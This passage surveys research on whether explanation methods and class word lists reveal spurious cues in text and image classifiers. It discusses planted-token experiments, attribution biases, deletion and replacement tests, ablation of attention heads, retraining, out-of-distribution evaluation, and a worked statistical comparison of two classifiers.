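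In a reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that some explanations may be effective after all. They first object to the measures. They constructed an ideal method that highlights the artifact exactly when the classifier uses it, and a random one that produces pure noise. On the measure for unknown artifacts, the ideal method scored 0.991 and the random one 0.996, so the measure couldn't distinguish between them.

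They propose replacing the human reader with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 image classifiers that rely on an artifact and 100 that don't.
2. Explain images with 70 classifiers of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell from an explanation which kind produced it.
3. Test it on explanations from the remaining 60. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is chance.

The ideal method scored 0.82 and the random one 0.51. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. On the second set, accuracy was at least 98% even for images that lacked the artifact and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the artifact in those heatmaps, so the explanations contained information that a person would miss.

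This changes the diagnosis more than the practical outlook. The second classifier had learned from 140 image classifiers whose reliance on that artifact the researchers already knew. Someone choosing between two finished text classifiers has no such collection. To build one, they would need to suspect a particular cue, and it would then be much easier to change that cue and rerun both text classifiers. The score also doesn't establish that the second classifier detected reliance on the artifact itself. Training on altered images may change a network in many ways, and the second classifier could have detected any of them.

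Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got more favourable results in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They planted three kinds of artifact in chest X-rays and compared five explanation methods with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. They found that SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and considered both reliable enough to identify faulty classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP, so the two results don't conflict.

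*Attri-Net* (2024) includes an explanation for each class, the closest equivalent in images to a class word list. The researchers had added the text "CXR-ROOM1" only to images of patients with an enlarged heart. The explanation for that class showed the text clearly, and the one for edema, a build-up of fluid, showed faint traces of it. The researchers conclude that the classifier also used the text to detect edema, because the two conditions often occur together. That is plausible, but the picture alone cannot rule out that the traces are an error in the explanation.

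### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in three text collections: short film-review sentences, long IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They inserted artificial tokens that didn't occur in the original texts, and set the label according to one of three rules:

- The presence of one token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if another particular token is also present.
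- Two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. An LSTM and BERT both learned the rules, reaching at least 99.7% accuracy on new texts with planted cues. Classifiers trained on the original data got exactly half of these texts right. On ordinary test texts, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the problem would have been hard to detect from held-out accuracy.

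Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the planted tokens each method ranked highest, checking the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table gives the results for the toxicity data. "Gradient size" is the length of the gradient vector at a word's embedding, and "gradient times input" is that vector's dot product with the embedding.

| Method | One token, LSTM | One token, BERT | Ordered pair, LSTM | Ordered pair, BERT |
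|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 37% | 99% | 56% | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 41% | 88% | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 100% | 41% | 95% | 47% |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 100% | 100% | 66% | 78% |

All these classifiers rely almost completely on the planted tokens. But a developer who used the gradient size would see the single token at the top of most of BERT's explanations and only about a third of the LSTM's, and would probably prefer the LSTM. With gradient times input, the same developer would prefer BERT. The developer's choice would depend on the explanation method, even though both classifiers are equally bad.

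LIME performs most similarly on the two classifiers, at least for the single token. Under the second rule, it found 85% of the tokens for the LSTM but only 59% for BERT, so good results on a simple cue don't guarantee good results on a slightly harder one. LIME also needs enough samples: with 100 samples instead of 3,000, it found the single token in 67% of BERT's explanations.

Details that a report might not mention also had large effects. Averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced the share of planted tokens found for BERT from 99% to between 41% and 44%. The average rank of the last planted token worsened from 1 to more than 40. For Integrated Gradients, changing the baseline from zeros to BERT's mask token raised the share from 41% to 69%. Bastings and colleagues think a poor configuration explains why an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues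 found single-token cues only 12% to 13% of the time.

These results are for single texts, and a word list that combines the explanations for a class could do better. If a token comes first in 41% of BERT's explanations and no other word comes first nearly as often, it will probably still be near the top of the combined list. The LSTM's low figure for the gradient size is also less of a problem than it seems, because the token's average rank was 2. But if a method consistently ranks the cue around 40th, combining its explanations won't move the cue near the top.

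The planted cues are also easier to find than most real ones. They always determine the label, whereas "Posting" only strongly indicates it, and they have no synonyms that the classifier could use instead. Bastings and colleagues explained one trained classifier in each condition, so their figures don't show how much results vary between training runs.

The experiment provides much less evidence about false alarms. Any word that takes a planted token's place at the top of the ranking is a false alarm in a sense, but Bastings and colleagues used the classifiers trained on the original data only to check accuracy. Explaining those classifiers on texts with planted tokens would show how often each method reports a token that the classifier does not use, which the second numbers in Adebayo and colleagues' results measure.

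### Whether some architectures are easier to explain

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared explanation methods on real texts without planted cues. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT five times each on natural language inference, film reviews and tweets. To measure faithfulness, they masked the words with the highest explanation scores in steps of 10% of the text and recorded how fast performance fell.

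The convolutional network had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of nine explanation methods. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that its simpler structure makes it easier to explain. But their measure has the weakness that Edin and colleagues found in AOPC, so the higher scores could instead mean that the convolutional network relies on fewer words than BERT.

Comparisons of methods within one architecture are safer. Gradient methods that use vector length were generally the most faithful, which matches Bastings and colleagues' results for BERT but not for the LSTM. Across five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human judgements, LIME averaged 0.81 for BERT on natural language inference, the best of any method. For the LSTM on film reviews, it averaged 0.23, below the 0.34 for random scores. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, which is a lot for LIME to cover with random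 deletions.

BERT's explanations agreed best with the words that people had marked as important, but they usually scored lower on faithfulness than the convolutional network's. A developer who chooses the classifier whose explanations look more sensible might therefore favour BERT, even if those explanations describe it less accurately.

### Preferences built into the explanation methods

Some false alarms may come from a method's tendency to favour certain words or positions. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as commas and full stops. Each sequence had a random label, so there was nothing to learn. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, with ten seeds each and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first.

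With no real cue, the top-ranked token should be equally likely to come from any position, and no type of token should be favored. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. The distances reported here are averages over the six methods.

| Tokens in the texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
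| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Commas and full stops | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations depended less on position and more on the type of token. Its word list could therefore contain more punctuation or common words than the other classifier's for reasons unrelated to any cue in the data.

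The plain gradient usually had the strongest preference for particular positions. For ModernBERT on the commas and full stops, it strongly favoured the start of the text. Newsgroup headers are also at the start, so a method with this preference could list "Posting" as important to a classifier that ignores it. BERT's explanations tended to favour the end, where posters put their signatures. It is unclear whether these preferences are strong enough to matter in posts of several hundred words. In a second experiment, with real sentences about causes and effects, BERT's explanations favoured the last sentence only slightly.

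Some of the preferences may come from the networks rather than the explanation methods, because a network trained on random labels still computes a function that may respond more strongly to the first token. But the six methods disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of them must have added preferences of their own. Kamp and colleagues also found that the usual tests, which remove either the top-ranked token or all the others, gave values near zero for every method. The tests couldn't single out the plain gradient because the predictions barely depended on any token.

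This complicates the case for using gradients with BERT. The size of the gradient almost never missed a planted cue in Bastings and colleagues' experiment, but a gradient method showed the strongest preferences when there was no cue. A method can have both a low miss rate and a high false alarm rate, because a strong cue may override a preference that is visible only when the cue is absent. The earlier comparison of transformers is consistent with this, since the gradient lists from a trained and an untrained model were about as similar as those from two trained models.

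Kamp and colleagues suggest being suspicious of a method whose results differ from those of the others, because the methods that differed most were usually also the most biased. That wouldn't have worked with the planted pairs, where gradient size gave different results from the other methods for BERT and was right.

### Unused words that accompany a prediction

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for a kind of false alarm they call explanatory inversion. An explanation is inverted if it is based on the classifier's output instead of on how the input led to that output. Such an explanation might give a high score to a word just because the word accompanies a prediction.

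In their text experiment, a sentence belongs to the positive class if it contains "apple" or "banana". They trained TinyBERT, a small transformer, on sentences labeled this way. They then inserted an irrelevant word, such as "peach", into 95% of the positive test sentences. The word was not a cue during training, so a good explanation should assign it little importance.

Their inversion score combines two quantities, both between 0 and 1. Reliance on outputs, $R$, is the correlation between changes in a word's score and changes in the prediction when they alter the word. Faithfulness, $F$, is the average effect of removing a word, weighted by its attribution score. The inversion score is

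$$\mathrm{IS}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

and lower is better. The table gives percentages before and after they inserted the word.

| Method | $R$ | $F$ | Inversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 7.4 → 46.0 | 14.2 → 11.0 | 60.9 → 70.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.9 → 20.1 | 12.4 → 5.9 | 62.3 → 68.0 |
| LIME | 3.2 → 5.4 | 18.0 → 17.5 | 58.0 → 58.5 |

On text, LIME hardly changed, while SHAP became much worse. This is a reason to prefer LIME for text if words the classifier doesn't use might be correlated with a class. On the tabular data, the two methods got worse by similar amounts.

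The high scores before the insertion are weaker evidence of a problem. The classifier's rule is another case of two interchangeable words. If a sentence contains both "apple" and "banana", removing either one changes nothing, so $F$ is zero even for an explanation that lists exactly those two words. $R$ is also questionable, because a faithful explanation should often change when the prediction does.

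The inserted word may also have been relevant to the classifier. TinyBERT starts with embeddings learned from ordinary text, in which "peach" is probably close to "apple" and "banana". It could have learned to respond to fruit in general, in which case a high score for "peach" would be correct. Tan and colleagues also don't report how often the inserted word ranked near the top of an explanation, so their results can't be converted into a false alarm rate for a word list.

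The proposed correction alters each word slightly several times, keeps only the alterations that leave the prediction unchanged, and lowers the word's score if the explanation was unstable. It reduced SHAP's inversion score after the insertion from 70.8 to 61.6. The correction assumes that a word's score should be stable whenever the prediction is, which is false for interchangeable words. If either "apple" or "banana" is enough for the prediction, removing "banana" leaves the prediction unchanged but makes "apple" indispensable, so the score for "apple" should rise.

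*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of language models with the effect of artificially strengthening each one. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect but did not predict its direction, where the correlation was −0.05 in the linear version of the experiment. These features aren't words, and strengthening a feature isn't the same as deleting a word. But if SHAP's scores for words were equally unreliable about direction, a class word list could contain the right words under the wrong class.

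## How to test whether a listed word drives the classifier

An explanation can miss a cue or include one that the classifier doesn't use, so a class word list can only suggest what to test. If "posting" is near the top, anyone who can run the classifier can test whether changing the word changes the predictions by editing it in some texts and running the classifier again. Texts that weren't used to make the list are best for this, because a word can rank high partly because of chance features of the texts that were.

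### Deleting a word or inserting it

In a deletion test, the tester removes a word from every text that contains it and records how much the predicted probabilities change. The AOPC measure does this for a whole list of words, while the test here is for a single word. In the mean change, a drop of 0.2 in one text cancels a rise of 0.2 in another, so it helps to report the mean absolute change as well.

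A word's effect can also depend on its neighbours. Ebert and colleagues cite the comment "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people", which gets a 0.85 probability of being toxic. They also found groups of comments labelled non-toxic in which "gay" was among the most important words, alongside "LGBT" and "homosexual". Averaging the effect of "gay" over all the comments that contain it would mix these cases.

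Deleting a word often leaves unnatural text. Without "Posting", the header "NNTP-Posting-Host" becomes "NNTP--Host", a string that no newsgroup program would write. This damage doesn't affect a linear model on word counts, which ignores word order, but it may be enough to change a transformer's prediction. The deletion test could therefore overstate the transformer's reliance on the word but not the linear model's. Deleting a control word that is about as common as the listed word but shouldn't matter to the class gives a rough idea of how much the damage alone changes predictions. This control doesn't help when the deletion changes the text's meaning, as with "not".

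In the reverse test, insertion, the tester adds the word to texts of another class and checks whether the predictions move towards the class the word is supposed to indicate. The two tests can give different results when a classifier combines words, as the table shows for three simple classifiers that give atheism a probability of either 1 or 0.

| The classifier predicts atheism if a post contains | Delete "posting" from a post with both words | Insert "posting" into a post with neither | Delete both words |
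|---|---|---|---|
| "posting" | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| "posting" or "host" | no change | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| "posting" and "host" | 1 → 0 | no change | 1 → 0 |

Deleting the whole group reveals the reliance in every row, but it doesn't show which word matters, and it damages the text more.

Mor and colleagues ran an insertion test on DeBERTa. They wrote short sentences by hand, each containing one of the ten highest-ranked words for a class, and added each sentence to all the texts with the opposite label. They then repeated the test with the listed word replaced or left out.

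| Class that the word indicates | Listed word | Substitute | Drop in accuracy with listed word (points) | Drop with substitute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine toy review | disappointed | unsatisfied | 32 | 2 |
| Genuine toy review | small | usual | 60 | 8 |
| Spam toy review | classic | board | 52 | 0 |
| Spam toy review | love | animals | 44 | 6 |
| Positive tweet | hand | (left out) | 44 | 2 |
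| Positive tweet | support | back | 62 | 1 |
| Negative tweet | crisis | situation | 62 | 2 |
| Negative tweet | crude | (left out) | 57 | 7 |

The drops in the last column are small, which rules out the explanation that any extra sentence would have confused the classifier. "Hand" and "crude" are the clearest cases of spurious cues, because buying hand sanitizer isn't a sign of a good mood and crude oil isn't a sign of a bad one. "Love" is less clearly spurious, since a game about love does differ from a game about animals.

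The size of the drops probably doesn't carry over to longer texts, because these texts had at most 200 characters and the added sentence made up a large part of the input. Eight hand-written sentences also can't establish how a typical word on the list would do.

### Replacing a word with a similar one

Replacing a word keeps the text readable, but the result depends on the substitute. If "terrible" becomes "dreadful" in a film review, a classifier that has learned both words should hardly change its prediction. Such a result would show that it doesn't rely on the exact word, though it may well rely on the meaning.

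Replacing a listed word with a near-synonym can fail to reveal a spurious cue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) builds some artificial cues from a single term, such as "honestly", and others from a set of synonyms that also includes "frankly speaking". If a classifier has learned the whole set, swapping one phrase for another in the set won't change its prediction, but deleting the phrase could.

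Names are easier to replace, because changing an actor's name in a review doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the film. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify film reviews. They put one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones, together about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. They then tested the classifier on about 10,000 other reviews, each with its original name and with each of the two planted names. The table gives accuracy averaged over four training runs.

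| True sentiment | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A planted name that pointed to the wrong class lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Nothing else in the reviews changed, so this is direct evidence that the classifier relies on the names. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, with a fifth of its occurrences in the other class, lowered accuracy by 4 points. A list made by adding up scores could easily leave out a name this rare.

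### Patterns that a word list cannot show

*UNMASK*, which appeared in August 2026, automates the replacement test and extends it to patterns such as sentence length and word overlap. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis, and the labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction and neutral. The procedure has six steps:

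1. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns from unlabelled training examples, with code to detect each one. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites what doesn't work. Merging patterns that are nearly the same leaves 172.
3. Fisher's exact test measures how strongly each pattern is associated with each label, first on 70% of a sample of 5,000 pairs and then on the rest. A pattern has to pass both times. A score based on strength, coverage and precision then selects ten.
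4. A screening test uses pairs that have the pattern but not the label it usually accompanies. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should still choose that label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but keeps the true label. The code from the first step confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
6. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

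A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second dataset, and found that 94 kept the true label and 98 removed the pattern.

The statistical steps need only the data, and both classifiers can share one set of edited pairs, so only the screening test and the final measurement have to be run for each classifier. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association with the label. *UNMASK* trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each, and every pattern got the same verdict in all three runs. The drops appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's drops were below 3 points for the patterns that only BERT uses.

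| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop after removal (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words in common | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 | Both |
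| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
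| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the strongest association is the only one that neither classifier seems to use. *UNMASK* interprets this as a correlation in the data that the classifiers didn't learn to rely on, but the evidence is weak. The test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points is larger than for two of the patterns that BERT does use. *UNMASK* estimates the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three.

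An effect that is significant in only one of BERT and RoBERTa doesn't prove that the two classifiers differ, and these three tests used only 47 to 78 pairs. The patterns also overlap, since every hypothesis with "no" or "none" contains a negation, and RoBERTa does rely on negation in general. The edits usually remove all the selected patterns in a pair at once, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

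On film reviews, *UNMASK* selected patterns such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". It had enough examples to test 13 of them on BERT and found that BERT relied on none, with an average change below 1 point. This matched the expectation in *UNMASK*, since such words express the sentiment that the task is about and so accompany a label for a legitimate reason. But the edits also had to keep the true label, so the result shows only that BERT can do without these words when others express the same opinion. Deleting "superb" without replacing it might still have a large effect.

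The result was the opposite for comments labelled for toxicity, where BERT and RoBERTa both relied on all ten patterns, including mentions of race, frequent use of "you", and insults such as "idiot". Removing the insults lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points, more than removing any other pattern. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic and a mention of race isn't, but the test only shows that the classifier relies on both, so a person has to judge which patterns are spurious.

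### Causal graphs without edited texts

Some properties of a text are hard to edit without changing others. Shortening a text, for example, usually also removes content. In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* (2023), Robeer, Bex and colleagues tried to infer the influence of such properties from unedited texts. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small version of RoBERTa, to classify Reddit comments as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. They described about 5,000 test comments by 24 properties, including length, forum, emojis, gendered words and the number of words associated with joy.

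The Fast Causal Inference algorithm tests which properties are still associated with each other, or with the prediction, when others are held constant. It then draws a graph from the results. An arrow from a property to the prediction means the property influences the prediction, and a double-headed arrow means something outside the graph influences both ends. The algorithm leaves some arrows undecided because several causal explanations fit the same data.

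The properties first have to contain enough information about the classifier. Robeer and colleagues check this by training a random forest to predict the classifier's answers from the 24 properties. The forest's F1 was 60% for the positive class but only 3% for the ambiguous class, so a missing arrow in the graph for ambiguous comments means very little.

The graphs were stable when Robeer and colleagues recalculated them on random subsets of the comments, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs of properties may be unconnected in every graph. With 24 properties and the prediction, there are 300 possible connections, so a score of 0.98 still allows about six to differ. A stable graph can also be wrong if the same hidden influence affects every subset.

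Causal graphs are most useful where experiments are impossible, but a tester can run a classifier on any text. An arrow from "number of words" to the prediction is a good reason to test the classifier on shortened and lengthened comments, but the results of that test are stronger evidence than the arrow.

### Switching off parts of a network

A tester can also disable the part of the network that responds to the cue, without changing the text. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) did this with convolutional networks that had 30 learned features each. Each feature responds to certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, ten crowd workers saw a word cloud of those phrases and chose the class it suggested. The researchers switched off a feature if the majority didn't choose the class for which the network used it. They then retrained only the last layer.

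One of their tests used the newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity, and its outside data were the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. The workers' answers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the prominent words for atheism had been names, such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider".

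The improvement on the web pages is good evidence that the disabled features were harmful. It is a less useful measure of how much the original network relied on "Keith", because one feature can respond to many phrases and the last layer was new.

Mixed features caused trouble in another experiment, on abusive language. Some features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because the phrases were abusive. Switching off the features they rejected made the gender bias worse. One annotator then rejected every feature with gendered words, 18 of 30 on average. That reduced the bias on the original dataset but lowered macro F1 by 4 points. The approach also becomes laborious for larger networks such as BERT, which has 768 features just before its last layer.

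Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of their planted actor names to a much smaller part of GPT-2. They ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral name of the same length and gender. Then they copied the internal values of one component at a time from one run to the other. Three attention heads, which are components that move information between words, had the largest direct effect on the prediction. These heads responded to the planted name and pushed the prediction towards the class associated with it.

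A misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on average. Switching off these heads reduced that loss to 6 points and hardly affected accuracy on reviews with their original names. The remaining loss was about 1 point for positive reviews and 11 for negative ones, so these heads didn't account for the whole effect. Other heads can also compensate for disabled ones.

The heads also provide a new attribution score. It distinguished planted names from neutral ones about as well as LIME did, with a wider gap between the two groups of scores, and needed one run of the network instead of LIME's 3,000. The score requires access to the network's internal values, and Eshuijs and colleagues tested it on one kind of planted cue.

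### Retraining without the words

Unlike deleting a word, retraining without it tests whether a new classifier can work without that word. The new classifier may rely on another cue instead.

For example, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a popular collection of real and fake news, with 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma applied linear classifiers to TF-IDF values under 20 conditions, varying the data cleaning, the vocabulary or the choice of test articles. The table gives results for logistic regression on randomly chosen test articles.

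| What the classifier receives | F1 for fake news |
|---|---|
| Only the article's subject label, no text | 1.000 |
| Title and text | 0.994 |
| The same, without duplicate articles | 0.987 |
| The same, without the agency's name | 0.989 |
| Without duplicates or the agency's name | 0.981 |
| Also without the 100 words with the largest coefficients | 0.960 |
| Also without the 1,000 words with the largest coefficients | 0.926 |

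"(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, yet removing the name lowers the score by only half a point. The first classifier may still have relied on the name, because the remaining text contains enough other signs of the source to replace it. The next most influential words included "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which are typical of web pages with pictures.

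Removing 1,000 words, and every two-word phrase that contains one of them, still leaves an F1 of 0.926. Verma concludes that the cue is a whole style of writing, which filtering out words can't remove. A developer who deleted the top twenty words and saw accuracy hold up might wrongly think the problem was solved, because the new classifier would still recognise Reuters by other signs. Those signs are also easy to learn, since 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933.

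### Data where the cue no longer works

To test whether relying on a cue does harm, you need data in which the cue no longer predicts the class. Verma trained classifiers on articles with some subject labels and tested them on articles with others. The table compares the best linear model with DistilBERT by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones (1 is perfect).

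| Test articles | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later dates | 0.9964 | 0.9999 |
| Other subjects | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |

DistilBERT is a better choice than the linear model on a random selection of articles, but it did worse in all five training runs on subjects outside the training data. Its validation F1, measured on articles with the training subjects, was 0.9995 and didn't show this weakness. The test on later dates didn't show it either, probably because Reuters' writing style changes little from year to year.

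The linear model's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on other subjects, mostly because a smaller share of those test articles were fake rather than because of spurious cues. F1 depends on this share, which was 12% for the other subjects and 46% for the random selection. With the share held equal, F1 was 0.94 for the linear model and 0.69 for DistilBERT.

Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of political statements that fact-checkers had rated. All the classifiers were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement true. But the statements average 18 words and the news articles more than 400, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

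A drop in performance on outside data doesn't show whether a particular cue caused it. The articles on other subjects differ from the training articles in topic, section and probably much else, and any of these differences could explain the drop. A more specific test changes only the relation between one cue and the class. HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is a poor guide to entailment, comes closer to this. In the *UNMASK* experiments, BERT was right on about 52% of the HANS pairs and RoBERTa on 74%. Both classifiers had relied on word overlap in the editing test, but this evidently harmed BERT much more.

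### A worked comparison

Suppose that "posting" is near the top of classifier A's list and missing from classifier B's. The tester trains each classifier five times with different seeds and decides in advance that a drop of 0.10 counts as material. Deleting "posting" from held-out posts about atheism lowers the predicted probability of atheism by 0.22 on average for A and 0.02 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over the five runs of each. The difference is 0.20, and its standard error is

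$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2}{5}+\frac{0.03^2}{5}}\approx0.019$$

The difference is more than ten times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.24, so chance differences between training runs can't explain it.

The tester then deletes a control word, "though", from posts where it is about as common as "posting". Next, the tester deletes all the header words together and, as a control, an equal number of ordinary words. The standard deviations are again 0.03.

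| Deleted words | Drop for A | Drop for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "posting" | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| "though" (control) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| All header words | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| As many ordinary words (control) | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

A relies on "posting", while B relies on it little or not at all. But B relies heavily on header words as a group, and the control deletion shows that this result isn't just an effect of removing so many words. The confidence interval for the difference in the third row runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so the data don't show that either classifier relies on headers more than the other. Someone who looked only at the first row would have chosen B for a strength it doesn't have. B probably treats several header words as interchangeable, and inserting them one at a time into posts without headers would test that.

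If deleting all the header words had lowered B's probability by only 0.04, the same as its control, the tester could have concluded that A relies on headers and B doesn't. The tester would then prefer B for web pages, unless it relied on some other cue, such as names. A test on real web pages would still be worthwhile, because B might rely on a cue the tester hadn't thought to delete.

These results are about two ways of training a classifier. For two finished classifiers, the uncertainty comes from the choice of posts instead. The tester would delete "posting" from the same posts for both classifiers and subtract one classifier's drop from the other's for each post. If these differences had a standard deviation of 0.25 across 400 posts, the standard error of their mean would be $0.25/\sqrt{400}$, or about 0.013.
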